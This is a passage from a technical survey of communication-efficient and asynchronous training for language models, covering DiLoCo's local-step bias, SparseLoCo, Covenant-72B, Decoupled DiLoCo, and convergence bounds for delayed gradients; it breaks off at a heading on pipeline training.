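The second worker's loss is steeper, so that worker almost reaches its minimum within a few steps and then barely moves, while the first worker keeps moving towards 0. With ten local steps, the pseudo-gradients cancel at about 0.60, although the true gradient there is −0.49. Outer momentum doesn't help, because the parameters still settle where the average pseudo-gradient is zero.

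A smaller inner learning rate reduces the bias. With γ = 0.01 and ten local steps, the resting point is 0.778. For small γ, local training reduces each worker's pull by a fraction of roughly γa(H − 1)/2, so the reduction is larger for steeper losses. Adding workers with the same two losses does not move the resting point.

Charles (2021), in *Convergence and Accuracy Trade-Offs in Federated Learning and Meta-Learning*, proves that on any quadratic loss, local training is equivalent to ordinary optimisation of a surrogate loss. *On the Outsized Importance of Learning Rates in Local Update Methods* (2020) shows that the workers' learning rate and number of local steps determine how much the surrogate differs from the true loss. The surrogate can also be easier to minimise. In the example, curvatures of 1 and 4 become 0.65 and 0.99. If these belonged to two directions of one loss, progress along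 the flat direction would no longer lag so far behind progress along the steep one. Charles describes this as a trade-off between speed and accuracy, so a run that stops early could gain more from the speed than it loses to the bias.

### Drift with identical data

If both workers had their minimum at 1, they would settle there for any H. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues, 2020) proves exponentially fast convergence in cases of this kind, such as models with enough parameters to fit all the data.

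Noise can cause drift even when the workers have identical losses. Glasgow, Yuan and Ma (2021), in *Sharp Bounds for Federated Averaging (Local SGD) and Continuous Perspective*, illustrate this with a loss that is x² to the right of zero and x²/10 to the left. Suppose the workers start at the minimum, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradient noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. After one step, half the workers are at 0.1 and half at −0.1, so their average is still 0. In the next step, the gradient pulls the first group back by 0.02 but the second group by only 0.002, because the loss is flatter on the left. The average is now −0.009. Even an infinite number of workers would not remove this shift, because it is a bias in the average.

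Glasgow and colleagues call the effect iterate bias. For convex, L-smooth losses and a small enough learning rate, it is at most of order γ²k^(3/2)Lσ after k steps, where σ² is the noise variance. The bias reaches this bound for some losses with a sudden change in curvature like the one above. If the curvature changes gradually, the bias is only of order γ³k².

The same theory shows how the cost of local steps grows. Suppose each worker takes T steps in total, in rounds of H. Let D be the initial distance to the minimum and let h measure how much the workers' gradients differ. For a well-chosen learning rate, the bound on the loss gap is of order

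LD²/T + σD/√(nT) + (Lσ²D⁴H/T²)^(1/3) + (Lh²D⁴H²/T²)^(1/3).

The first two terms do not depend on H. The third comes from noise and grows as H^(1/3), while the fourth comes from data heterogeneity and grows as H^(2/3). Going from 15 to 500 local steps roughly triples the third term and multiplies the fourth by about ten. Glasgow and colleagues prove a lower bound that matches the first three terms and nearly matches the fourth, so a better proof can't remove the penalty for local steps under the same assumptions. Adding workers shrinks only the second term, so the third and fourth terms become a larger share of the total.

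Language model pretraining mostly avoids the fourth term, because shuffled text gives all workers nearly the same loss function. The milder drift caused by noise remains. However, these results cover plain SGD with convex losses, not AdamW with outer momentum.

Douillard and colleagues also tried the harder case, in which each of eight workers trained on a different kind of text, grouped by clustering. Training was slower at first, but the final perplexity was 15.02, slightly better than the 15.08 reached with shuffled text.

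The best number of local steps, H, may also change during a run. *AutoLoCo* (2026) varies H and the outer optimiser's settings during training.

### Combining local steps with compression

DiLoCo communicates rarely, but each pseudo-gradient it sends is as large as a gradient. *Qsparse-local-SGD* (Basu, Data and colleagues, 2019) had already combined local steps with sparsification, quantisation and error feedback. It first applies Top-k or Rand-k, then quantises the surviving entries. If the quantiser is QSGD with s levels and k < s², the combined contraction factor is (1 − k/s²)k/d, which is half that of Top-k alone when s² = 2k.

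Basu and colleagues proved that the method converges at the same rate as ordinary distributed SGD, for convex and non-convex losses. On an image classifier and a small logistic regression problem, it reached the target accuracy with 15 to 20 times fewer bits than earlier methods. Its workers use plain SGD without outer momentum, and both choices work poorly for language models.

DeMo (Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma, 2024) compresses the messages that workers exchange when training a language model, without using local steps. Each worker adds its gradients to a momentum vector, cuts this vector into chunks and applies a discrete cosine transform, a method from image compression that rewrites each chunk as a sum of waves. The worker sends the largest coefficients and subtracts their contribution from its momentum, so the momentum also stores the compression error. The model is then updated using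 only the sign of each entry in the combined message.

### SparseLoCo

SparseLoCo brings AdamW, local steps and Top-k together. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, replace DiLoCo's outer momentum with error feedback. After computing its pseudo-gradient Δᵢ, each worker proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the pseudo-gradient to a slightly reduced stored error: pᵢ = 0.95eᵢ + Δᵢ.
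2. It divides pᵢ into chunks of 4,096 entries, keeps the largest entries in each chunk and rounds them to 2 bits. This gives the message mᵢ.
3. It stores the rest: eᵢ ← pᵢ − mᵢ.
4. All workers subtract α times the average message from the shared model.

The factor of 0.95 departs from classic error feedback. A contribution that waits 20 rounds shrinks to 36% of its size, so the messages no longer add up to everything the workers computed.

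Two of the four authors, Amir Sarfi and Joel Lidin, work at Covenant AI, which used SparseLoCo to train Covenant-72B and therefore has an interest in its success. Their main comparison trains models with 512 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, with eight workers and, for DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, 15 local steps:

| Method | Density | Message size | Synchronisations | Total | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
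| Data parallelism with AdamW | 100% | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo | 0.78% | 10.0 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 17.2 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 5.45 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

At 3.12% density, SparseLoCo's loss is 0.01 above that of ordinary data parallelism, and its total traffic is about 890 times lower. Fewer synchronisations account for a factor of 15 and shorter messages for a factor of 59. The positions of the transmitted entries take up most of each message, at about 6.6 bits per entry compared with 2 bits for the value.

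The totals count each worker's own message once. In a ring all-reduce among eight workers, each worker sends 1.75 times the size of the gradient. Adding sparse messages with different positions produces a larger message, so in a simple ring each worker instead sends seven separate messages. Counting all this traffic, the saving is about 220-fold.

The near-tie with data parallelism also depends on the setting. With 50 local steps, going from eight to 32 workers raised the best SparseLoCo loss from 2.78 to 2.88 and DiLoCo's from 2.81 to 2.93, while data parallelism stayed at 2.69. This fits the theory, in which drift does more harm as local steps and workers increase. On a larger model of 2 billion parameters, with 16 workers and 50 local steps, the losses were close, at 2.34 for data parallelism, 2.36 for SparseLoCo and 2.37 for DiLoCo.

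Sarfi and colleagues also tested DeMo with parts of it removed. Removing the cosine transform raised the loss only from 2.83 to 2.87, but removing both the transform and the chunks raised it to 3.48. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from keeping a few large entries from crowding out the rest, which either the transform or the chunks can do. In SparseLoCo, the transform made the loss slightly worse.

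### Why Top-k fails in plain DiLoCo

Applying Top-k to DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients gives poor results at low densities, with or without error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that the outer momentum preserves the large entries Top-k selects until they dominate later updates.

The formula for the outer step makes this plausible. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.9, an entry of size s in a single message moves its parameter by 1.33s immediately and by 7s in total over the following rounds. In ordinary DiLoCo, fresh pseudo-gradients correct this movement every round. At a density of 3.12%, a worker sends a given entry once every 32 rounds on average, so nearly all of the movement could happen before that worker sends a correction.

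Removing the momentum from ordinary DiLoCo raises the loss from 2.76 to 2.87, so that isn't a solution either. The authors argue that SparseLoCo can do without momentum because error feedback provides a similar benefit. Momentum follows m ← βm + Δ. SparseLoCo's stored error follows the same rule, except that each worker keeps its own error and subtracts what it sends.

They tested the two differences separately. Giving each worker its own momentum and averaging the results changes nothing, because the formula is linear, and the measured loss was 2.759. When they also deleted the largest 25% of momentum entries after every round, much as Top-k empties the stored error, the loss was 2.761. During the first 20 rounds, each worker's depleted momentum still pointed in a similar direction to the full momentum, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.75.

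If the stored error acts as momentum, sending more data can make training worse, because a worker that sends almost everything has almost no stored error. A test with 178 million parameters is also consistent with this, as the loss was lowest at 3.12% density (2.91) and rose to 2.99 at 50%. All of this evidence is experimental, and no theorem yet shows that the stored error accelerates training as momentum does.

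A newer method, *SPICE* (Cagnasso, Kopyshevskiy and colleagues, 2026), shows that outer momentum and Top-k can work together. It drops the shared model and lets each worker exchange selected parameter values with a few changing partners. SPICE uses both error feedback and outer Nesterov momentum, and with 32 workers it reached a lower loss than the other partner-based methods in the comparison. Each worker also adds its complete local update to its momentum, including the entries it didn't send. Momentum may therefore be harmful only when it is computed from sparse messages alone.

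### Covenant-72B

The run that produced Covenant-72B, introduced in the first section, is the largest test of SparseLoCo. It covered about 1.1 trillion tokens, with an average of 16.9 participants contributing to each round and at least 70 taking part overall. Anyone could join, so a program called Gauntlet checked on small samples of text whether contributions lowered the loss, and chose which to include. The system also rescaled the accepted pseudo-gradients according to their median length, so that no participant could dominate the average.

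The reported bandwidth and timing are inconsistent. Participants sent 64 of every 4,096 entries, with 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position, so a message for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB. Uploading it at the stated limit of 110 Mbit/s would take 143 seconds, and downloading 16 such messages at 500 Mbit/s would take more than eight minutes. Yet Lidin and colleagues report an average of 70 seconds for the whole exchange. The figures would roughly agree if the limits were in megabytes per second, which is eight times faster. In that case, a plain ring all-reduce would have taken about 40 minutes per step instead of the five and a half hours calculated earlier.

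Lidin and colleagues compare the model with two trained in conventional data centres and two trained over the internet. The scores are percentages of correct answers, without examples in the prompt:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72B | 1.1T | Internet, SparseLoCo | 56.8 | 80.6 | 67.1 |
| LLM360 K2 | 65B | 1.4T | Data centre | 53.8 | 82.9 | 65.5 |
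| LLaMA-2-70B | 70B | 2T | Data centre | 57.4 | 84.3 | 65.6 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10B | 1T | Internet, DiLoCo | 44.8 | 70.3 | 32.7 |
| Psyche Consilience | 40B | 1.2T | Internet, DeMo | 31.1 | 63.7 | 24.2 |

Covenant-72B scores slightly higher than both data-centre models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and lower on HellaSwag, which tests how well a model completes everyday descriptions, so heavily compressed training with local steps can produce a competent model of this size. The comparison can't isolate how much the bias hurts performance, because the models also differ in their data, training recipes and number of tokens. An ordinary data-parallel run on the same data would make it possible to measure this, but Sarfi and colleagues consider one impractical at this scale.

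The loss stopped improving late in the run, and lowering the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65 helped. An error floor that depends on the learning rate could explain this, but so could ordinary gradient noise.

### Decoupled DiLoCo and its quorum

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo still wait for every participant at the end of a round. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* removes this wait. It divides the chips into groups called learners, each with its own copy of the model, and a separate program, the syncer, maintains the shared version. The system splits the model into 24 fragments and synchronises one at each step, so each fragment is synchronised every 24 steps. Learners continue training during the exchange and receive the updated fragment two steps later.

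The syncer needs reports from only K of the M learners, a minimum called the quorum. It leaves out learners that are slow or broken and weights the others by

tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken),

counted since the learner last received that fragment. A learner that took half as many steps at full batch size has half the usual weight. One that took all its steps with half the batch has a quarter.

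The usual setting is K = 1, so that a single working learner can keep the run going. On its own, this rule is costly. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model and eight learners of different speeds, the syncer often merged only one learner at a time. Adding a grace window, in which the syncer uses spare time to wait for more reports, repaired the damage:

| Quorum | Grace window | Useful working time | Average text score | Average vision score |
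|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
| 1 of 8 | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| 1 of 8 | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

With the window in place, the measured loss in quality is small. After 1 trillion tokens, a 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8 on text with eight learners and 70.1 with ordinary data parallelism. Under simulated failures among 1.2 million chips, it scored 69.8 with eight learners and 69.7 with data parallelism, while useful working time was 88% and 58% respectively. A mixture-of-experts model lost half a point on text without failures but none with failures, which suggests that the differences are mostly chance. These runs used up to thousands of real chips and simulated the rest.

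### Outer optimisers for old pseudo-gradients

Systems that don't wait for an exchange to finish have to use pseudo-gradients computed from an older shared model. In the simplest case, every update is one round late. *LACCO* (2026) calls this Delayed DiLoCo and notes that the delay can slow convergence. Eager DiLoCo replaces each worker's share of the old average with its newest pseudo-gradient. This makes the update more current, but every worker applies a slightly different update, so their models can drift apart.

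Delays become longer and more uneven when workers differ in speed. Al Asif, Diem and colleagues (2026), in *HeLoCo*, trained a small model on five workers that took between 0.74 and 7.5 seconds per step. The fastest worker supplied 58% of all updates, and its updates were on average less than one outer update old. Updates from the two slowest workers were about 14 and 17 outer updates old.

HeLoCo compares each tensor of an arriving pseudo-gradient, such as one weight matrix, with the outer momentum. It leaves the tensor alone if the two point in similar directions, turns it towards the momentum if they are nearly perpendicular, and removes part of the opposing component if they conflict. Workers also start from a prediction of where the model will be next. When all workers had similar data, HeLoCo reached a final loss of 7.35, compared with 7.89 for standard Nesterov momentum. A simpler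 method that uses only the prediction reached 7.41, so correcting individual tensors added little.

HeLoCo's correction could also introduce bias. In the two-worker example above, the workers' gradients point in opposite directions at the true optimum, and both are needed to keep the model there. If a fast worker contributes most of the momentum, a rule that weakens updates that oppose the momentum will favour that worker's data.

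Shah and Sun of FLock.io reduce the weight of old pseudo-gradients instead. Their method, CGAD, multiplies an update with a delay of τ rounds by e^(−0.2τ) and by a second factor that falls to zero at τ = 32, then passes the result to an outer Adam optimizer. An update eight rounds old keeps 17% of its original weight, and one 16 rounds old keeps 2%. Adam's rescaling largely cancels any constant factor, so the weighting can have much effect only when delays vary.

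In their tests on a model with 1 billion parameters, standard Nesterov momentum diverged, with losses of 241 at a delay of eight rounds and 319 at 16. CGAD's losses were 9.94 and 7.44. Guessing every token at random would give a loss of 10.83, so the model trained with CGAD at a delay of eight had learned very little. The lower loss at the longer delay suggests that chance had a large effect on the results. CGAD prevented divergence, but the runs lasted only 150 rounds of eight local steps, which is too short to show how good a fully trained model would be.

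## Asynchronous workers and gradients from older models

Ordinary gradients, like the pseudo-gradients at the end of the previous section, can be late because some workers are slower than others. In asynchronous SGD, a server holds the current model and no worker waits for another. Whenever a worker finishes a gradient, the server immediately uses it for an update and sends that worker the new model. This creates two kinds of bias. One comes from the age of the gradients and shrinks with the learning rate. The other arises when fast workers, or examples that take little time to process, get too much weight, and a lower learning rate doesn't generally remove it.

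### One fast and one slow worker

Suppose one worker needs 1 minute per gradient and another needs 3.5 minutes. Both start from the model x₀.

| Time | Gradient from | Computed on | Applied to | Delay | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | Fast worker | x₀ | x₀ | 0 | x₁ |
| 2 min | Fast worker | x₁ | x₁ | 0 | x₂ |
| 3 min | Fast worker | x₂ | x₂ | 0 | x₃ |
| 3.5 min | Slow worker | x₀ | x₃ | 3 | x₄ |
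| 4 min | Fast worker | x₃ | x₄ | 1 | x₅ |

The delay τ is the number of updates the server made between sending out a model and receiving the gradient computed on it. Synchronous SGD would have made one update in the first 3.5 minutes, with the fast worker idle for most of that time.

Maranjyan, Tyurin and Richtárik (2025), in *Ringmaster ASGD*, trace asynchronous SGD to a 1986 paper by Tsitsiklis, Bertsekas and Athans. It became popular in machine learning in 2011 with Hogwild!, in which processors with a shared memory change individual parameters without locking them, so one processor can overwrite another's work. This is rare if each gradient affects only a few parameters. Koloskova, Stich and Jaggi (2022), in *Sharper Convergence Guarantees for Asynchronous SGD for Distributed and Federated Learning*, consider such sparse gradients an unrealistic assumption for modern models, and their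 theory treats each update as one complete step.

### A bias that shrinks with the learning rate

A late gradient is an unbiased estimate for the old model xₜ₋τ, but the server applies it to the current model xₜ. For an L-smooth loss, the first section's limit on the error of an outdated gradient becomes

‖∇f(xₜ₋τ) − ∇f(xₜ)‖ ≤ L‖xₜ − xₜ₋τ‖

If every gradient has norm at most G, the τ steps in between, taken with learning rate γ, move the model by at most γτG. The bias is then at most LγτG. Unlike an absolute bias, this bound shrinks with the learning rate.

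A fixed delay can prevent gradient descent from converging, but it does not change the point where gradient descent would converge. Once the model stops changing, the old copy and the current one are identical, so the bias is zero.

### When delay makes training unstable

Take the loss f(x) = λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, and let every gradient arrive τ steps late:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γλxₜ₋τ

Without a delay, each step multiplies x by 1 − γλ, so x shrinks to zero if γλ is between 0 and 2. With a delay of one step, x keeps moving in the old direction after it reaches the minimum. If γλ = 1 and the first two values are 1, the sequence is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, and it repeats forever. For smaller γλ the swings shrink to zero, and for larger γλ they grow.

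Giladi, Nacson and colleagues (2019), in *At Stability's Edge*, derived the limit for any fixed delay. Solutions of the form xₜ = zᵗ, with z a complex number, must satisfy

z^τ (1 − z) = γλ.

At the limit, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so z has length 1 and rotates by some angle θ per step. The length of 1 − z is then 2 sin(θ/2) and its angle is (θ − π)/2. Since γλ is a positive number, the angles on the left have to cancel. This gives τθ + (θ − π)/2 = 0, or θ = π/(2τ + 1). Other angles also work, but they correspond to larger values of γλ. Training is therefore stable only if

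γλ < 2 sin(π/(2(2τ + 1))).

| Delay τ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 32 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on γλ | 2 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

For long delays the limit is about π/(2τ + 1), so doubling the delay roughly halves the largest safe learning rate. *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation with λ = 1 and a learning rate of γ = 0.2 in which training diverged at a delay of 10. This agrees with the formula, which allows that learning rate only up to a delay of 7. When there are many parameters, the direction with the largest curvature sets the limit. Pipeline training of language models produces fixed delays like these, but the delays of asynchronous workers vary. Giladi and colleagues found numerically that with random delays, the safe learning rate is still inversely proportional to the average delay.

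They also tested the rule on neural networks. They trained the image classifier VGG-11 without delay until it converged, then introduced a delay and found the highest learning rate at which the model stayed where it was. That rate was inversely proportional to the delay. In another test, they trained ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10 with a delay of 32. With the usual small-batch settings, its accuracy was 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Dividing the large-batch learning rate by the delay raised accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 90.4% for synchronous training on equally large batches. With 30% more training, the asynchronous run reached 91.7%.

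Momentum makes the instability worse, because it prolongs the effect of gradients that are already old. When Giladi and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet asynchronously, the error was 28.1% with standard momentum and 25.5% without it, compared with 23.8% for synchronous training.

### Why one very late gradient does little harm

The stability limit suggests that delay always slows training, but noise often requires a low learning rate anyway. A short proof by Maranjyan and colleagues shows how the two interact. Assume that every delay is below R and that γ ≤ 1/(2L). One step then satisfies

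E f(xₜ₊₁) ≤ f(xₜ) − (γ/2)‖∇f(xₜ)‖² − (γ/4)‖∇f(xₜ₋τ)‖² + (γL²/2)‖xₜ − xₜ₋τ‖² + γ²Lσ²/2,

where σ² is the variance of a single worker's gradient. This is the descent inequality for biased SGD, with the smoothness bound in place of the bias and an extra term for the progress made by the old gradient.

The distance ‖xₜ − xₜ₋τ‖ is itself the result of fewer than R earlier steps, each along an old gradient. If γ ≤ 1/(2RL), these distances are so short that, summed over the run, their contribution is at most the extra progress term plus another γ²Lσ²/2 per step. The old gradients cancel, leaving

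average of E‖∇f‖² over the run ≤ 2F/(γT) + 2γLσ²,

where F is the initial loss gap and T the number of steps. Apart from a factor of two in the noise term, this is the bound for SGD without delay. The delay matters only through the condition γ ≤ 1/(2RL), which is within a factor of about three of the stability limit, so a better proof couldn't relax it much.

Reaching an expected squared gradient of ε takes at most about

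8RLF/ε + 16σ²LF/ε²

steps. The first term contains the delay but grows more slowly as ε shrinks. If σ² is 50 times ε, noise alone requires a learning rate of ε/(4Lσ²), which already satisfies the delay condition for delays of up to 99 steps. Larger batches on each worker reduce σ² and so make delays more costly.

If the server uses every gradient at the same learning rate, this bound requires R to exceed the largest delay of the run. *Asynchronous SGD Beats Minibatch SGD Under Arbitrary Delays* (Mishchenko, Bach and colleagues, 2022) shows that this requirement is pessimistic. If one worker takes a microsecond per gradient and another takes a second, the slow worker's gradient has a delay of about a million updates. But nearly all the other gradients are fresh, so one bad step in a million should do little damage.

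The average delay is a better measure, and it depends on the number of workers. Every update adds one to the delay of each gradient that another worker is still computing. With n busy workers, the total delay grows by n − 1 per update, so the average delay is n − 1 however much the workers differ in speed, provided the total includes unfinished gradients. In the timeline above, the delays add up to 4 after five updates, and the slow worker's next gradient is already one update old, so the average is (4 + 1)/5 = 1.

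If the server ignores the most delayed gradients, a convergence guarantee can depend on the average delay instead of the largest. Since delays can't be negative, at most half of the gradients can have more than twice the average delay. Ignoring those means the run needs at most about twice as many gradients, and the largest remaining delay is at most twice the average. Koloskova and colleagues use an argument of this kind.

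Mishchenko and colleagues reach a similar result by comparing the real model with an imaginary one in which each gradient takes effect as soon as a worker starts computing it. The two models differ only by the n − 1 unfinished gradients, however long these take to compute. If gradients have norm at most G and the step size is γ, the gap is at most γ(n − 1)G. The unfinished gradients correspond to the stored error in error feedback, where the model minus the stored error is updated with uncompressed gradients.

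Without a limit on gradient length, they cap the learning rate of each gradient at 1/(4Lτ). After T gradients, the expected squared gradient is then at most of order

nLF/T + √(LFσ²/T).

The table gives the corresponding numbers of steps, without constant factors, L and F:

| Source of the bound | Learning rate | Steps to reach ε |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | Fixed | σ²/ε² + (largest delay)/ε |
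| Koloskova and colleagues | Fixed | σ²/ε² + √(average × largest delay)/ε |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Lower, or zero, for late gradients | σ²/ε² + (average delay)/ε |
| Mishchenko and colleagues | Lower for late gradients | σ²/ε² + n/ε |

For the two workers whose speeds differ by a factor of a million, the delay term is about 1,000,000/ε in the first row, 1,000/ε in the second, and on the order of 1/ε in the last two.

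Synchronous SGD needs about the number of gradients in the last row, but it has to wait for the slowest worker in every round. Koloskova and colleagues give an example with 900 clients that need 10 seconds per gradient and 100 that need 60. With ten randomly chosen clients working at a time, ten gradients take 15 seconds on average without synchronisation and 42.5 seconds with it. The comparison assumes that the server's own work takes no time.

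### When speed changes the loss being minimised

The second bias appears when workers have different data. In the previous section's example, one worker had the loss x²/2 and the other 2(x − 1)², and the average loss had its minimum at x = 0.8. Suppose the first is the fast worker in the timeline, which delivers 3.5 gradients for each one from the slow worker. The server then minimises a weighted loss in which the fast worker's loss has 78% of the weight. The updates balance where 3.5x + 4(x − 1) = 0, at x ≈ 0.53. Training at a low learning rate settles close to this point, although the gradient of the average loss there is about −0.67.

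Lowering the learning rate for late gradients makes this worse, because slow workers then get even less weight. Koloskova and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed learning rate in this case, and have the server pick the worker for each new gradient uniformly at random, even if that worker is still busy. Every worker then contributes equally in the long run, and their bound has no error floor. But as Mishchenko and colleagues point out, this gives up much of the speed advantage of asynchronous training, because the slowest worker has to compute as many gradients as the fastest.

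Mishchenko and colleagues let fast workers contribute more gradients than slow ones and accept the error that results. If each worker's gradient differs from the average gradient by at most h, their error bound contains an extra term of order h², which neither more steps nor a lower learning rate reduces. This is absolute bias, as defined earlier. It is small in a data centre that divides a large shuffled dataset among its workers.

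Even workers with identical data can produce this bias if some examples take longer to process than others. Dahan, Reshef and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Order to Asynchronous SGD*, give language models as an example. Training systems often group texts by length, and gradients from long texts arrive later because they need more computation. At any moment, the model has therefore learned from too few long texts. With a fixed learning rate, those gradients arrive eventually, but if the server discards every gradient delayed beyond a certain limit, it may exclude long texts altogether.

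The guarantees for delay-dependent learning rates assume that delay and data are independent, so they don't apply here. Mishchenko and colleagues give a bound for a fixed learning rate that avoids this assumption, but it requires gradient norms of at most G and adds a term of order (nLFG/T)^(2/3).

Dahan and colleagues propose a form of momentum that works in both situations:

m ← (1 − β)m + β(1 − β)^τ g

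The model then moves by the learning rate times m. Ordinary momentum multiplies the weight of an on-time gradient by (1 − β)^τ over τ steps. Here, a gradient that arrives τ steps late starts at that reduced weight, so m equals the momentum of a run without delays, except for the n − 1 gradients still missing.

This rule also weakens late gradients, but less when β is smaller. Over the whole run, a gradient with a delay of 10 keeps 35% of its influence at β = 0.1 and 90% at β = 0.01. In the theorems, both β and the learning rate are smaller for longer runs. For non-convex losses, the method matches the best earlier bounds whether or not delays depend on the data. Its advantage is that it handles both cases with one algorithm and a fixed learning rate.

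The improvement for convex losses is larger. The earlier bound for data-dependent delays was of order DG√(n/T), where D is the diameter of the region being searched. Since n equally fast workers compute n times as many gradients in the same time, T grows in proportion to n, and adding workers didn't improve the bound. With a second round of averaging, Dahan and colleagues obtain a leading term of order Dσ/√T, which doesn't contain n.

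### Discarding late gradients to save time

Discarding late gradients wastes computation, so the step count alone can't determine how many to keep. Maranjyan and colleagues' method, Ringmaster ASGD, ignores every gradient whose delay is R or more and gives the worker the current model. In a variant, the server stops such computations before they finish. With R = 1 the method accepts only fresh gradients, and with no limit it is ordinary asynchronous SGD. Maranjyan and colleagues set R to σ²/ε, rounded up, because up to that point the delay term in the step count is no larger than the noise term. This choice doesn't depend on the workers' speeds.

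Suppose worker i needs sᵢ seconds per gradient, and number the workers from fastest to slowest. The time Ringmaster needs is, up to a constant factor, the smallest value over all m of

Hₘ × (LF/ε + σ²LF/(mε²)),

where Hₘ is the harmonic mean of s₁ to sₘ. This is as fast as choosing the best number of fast workers in advance and ignoring the rest. It also matches a lower bound that Tyurin and Richtárik proved in 2023, so no method of this type can have a substantially better worst-case guarantee. The known guarantee for ordinary asynchronous SGD always uses all n workers.

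The difference grows with the number of slow workers. If sᵢ = √i and σ²/ε = 100, the guaranteed time for ordinary asynchronous SGD starts to rise again beyond about 100 workers, because the extra workers are slow and add delay. With 10,000 workers, this guaranteed time is about five times Ringmaster's.

Asynchrony isn't necessary for this guarantee. Rennala SGD, which Tyurin and Richtárik introduced along with the lower bound, collects a batch of gradients for the current model, ignores gradients from older ones and makes a single update. It has the same worst-case time as Ringmaster, so the evidence for preferring Ringmaster comes from experiments. Maranjyan and colleagues simulated 6,174 workers on a quadratic loss with 1,729 parameters, where worker i needed roughly i seconds per gradient. Ringmaster was faster than both Rennala and asynchronous SGD with delay-dependent learning rates.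 Maranjyan (2025), in *First Provably Optimal Asynchronous SGD for Homogeneous and Heterogeneous Data*, reports the same result for a two-layer network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both tests are far smaller than language-model training.

They also leave out the cost of communication. *Ringmaster ASGD* counts only computing time, but its workers send a message for every gradient. *Birch SGD* (2025) gives a bound for n equal workers that includes sending time:

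(computing time + sending time) × (LF/ε + σ²LF/(nε²)),

up to a constant factor. If sending a gradient takes ten times as long as computing it, the bound becomes eleven times as large. Asynchrony therefore helps with uneven worker speeds but does little for a slow network, where local steps or compression are more useful.

Ringmaster's guarantee also assumes that all workers draw from the same data. Maranjyan's dissertation presents Ringleader ASGD for workers with different data. The method keeps a table with an entry for each worker so that a fast worker doesn't count for more than a slow one. Ringleader also matches the lower bound for its setting without leaving workers idle or discarding gradients. With 100 simulated workers on MNIST and a similar set of clothing images, it was faster than Malenia SGD, a synchronous method with the same theoretical guarantee.

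### Throttling fast workers

Limiting the fast workers is another option. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (Otsuka, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) presents Throttle, a method designed for training with malicious participants, who could otherwise flood the server with updates. A worker's first gradient in a round has weight 1/n, and the following ones have weights 1/q, 1/q², 1/q³ and so on, where q > 1. The round ends when every worker has sent at least one gradient. The server then discards unfinished gradients and sends every worker the current model.

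A very large q leaves only the first gradients, as in synchronous SGD, and as q approaches 1 the method approaches asynchronous SGD. For values in between, a worker's total weight in a round stays below 1/n + 1/(q − 1). Otsuka and colleagues prove convergence when workers have the same data and gradients have bounded norm. If B workers are malicious, the error floor includes a term of order G²B²/(q − 1)², which shrinks as q grows, so stronger throttling gives better protection.

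Throttling doesn't give the workers equal weight, however. With 40 workers and q = 1.5, a worker that reports once has a weight of 0.025, while the weight of one that reports many times approaches 2.025, or 81 times as much. If the workers had different data, the loss would still give more weight to the fast workers' data.

Throttle also did well without attackers. In a least-squares test with 40 workers, Otsuka and colleagues had one worker pause for 100 times its computing time after every gradient. With q = 1.1, Throttle ended with a lower loss than synchronous or ordinary asynchronous SGD after the same number of computed gradients. They attribute this to the slightly higher learning rate that throttling allowed. Because they compared the methods by gradients computed rather than by time, the test doesn't show how much time Throttle would save.

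### Late gradients with extreme noise

Most of these bounds assume that the gradient noise has a finite variance σ². In transformers, the networks behind language models, a few gradients can be so large that this assumption describes the noise poorly. *Asynchronous Heavy-Tailed Optimization* (Sun, Yao and colleagues, 2026) assumes only that the average of ‖noise‖^α is finite for some α between 1 and 2. In its method, workers take several local steps and clip each entry of the gradient to a maximum size.

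With suitable settings, the gradient norm falls as T^(−(α−1)/(3α−2)) after T updates, the best possible rate under this assumption. For α = 1.5 the rate is T^(−1/5), compared with T^(−1/4) when the variance is finite. The largest delay may grow as T^(α/(2(3α−2))), or T^0.3 for α = 1.5, which is about 63 for a million updates, up to a constant factor.

Sun and colleagues also analyse a version that divides each update by its delay. It can converge even if delays have no upper limit, because a few very late updates hardly affect the result. But it also gives slow workers less influence, so the reweighting problem could return if their data differ from other workers' data. Another version tries to correct late updates instead of shrinking them. It estimates how much the gradient has changed since the worker received its model, using the squares of the gradient's entries as an easily computed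 substitute for the curvature. In image and language tasks, their methods reached better accuracy for a given running time than earlier synchronous and asynchronous methods.

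## Delayed gradients in pipeline training

In a pipeline, gradients can be late even when all devices are equally fast. Each batch takes time to pass through the stages and back, and if the stages update their weights in the meantime, its gradient is for an older version of the model. This delay is fixed and every example still counts in full, so the only bias is one that shrinks with the learning rate. Its effect on language models ranges from severe to barely measurable, depending on the schedule and the optimiser.

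### The PipeDream schedule

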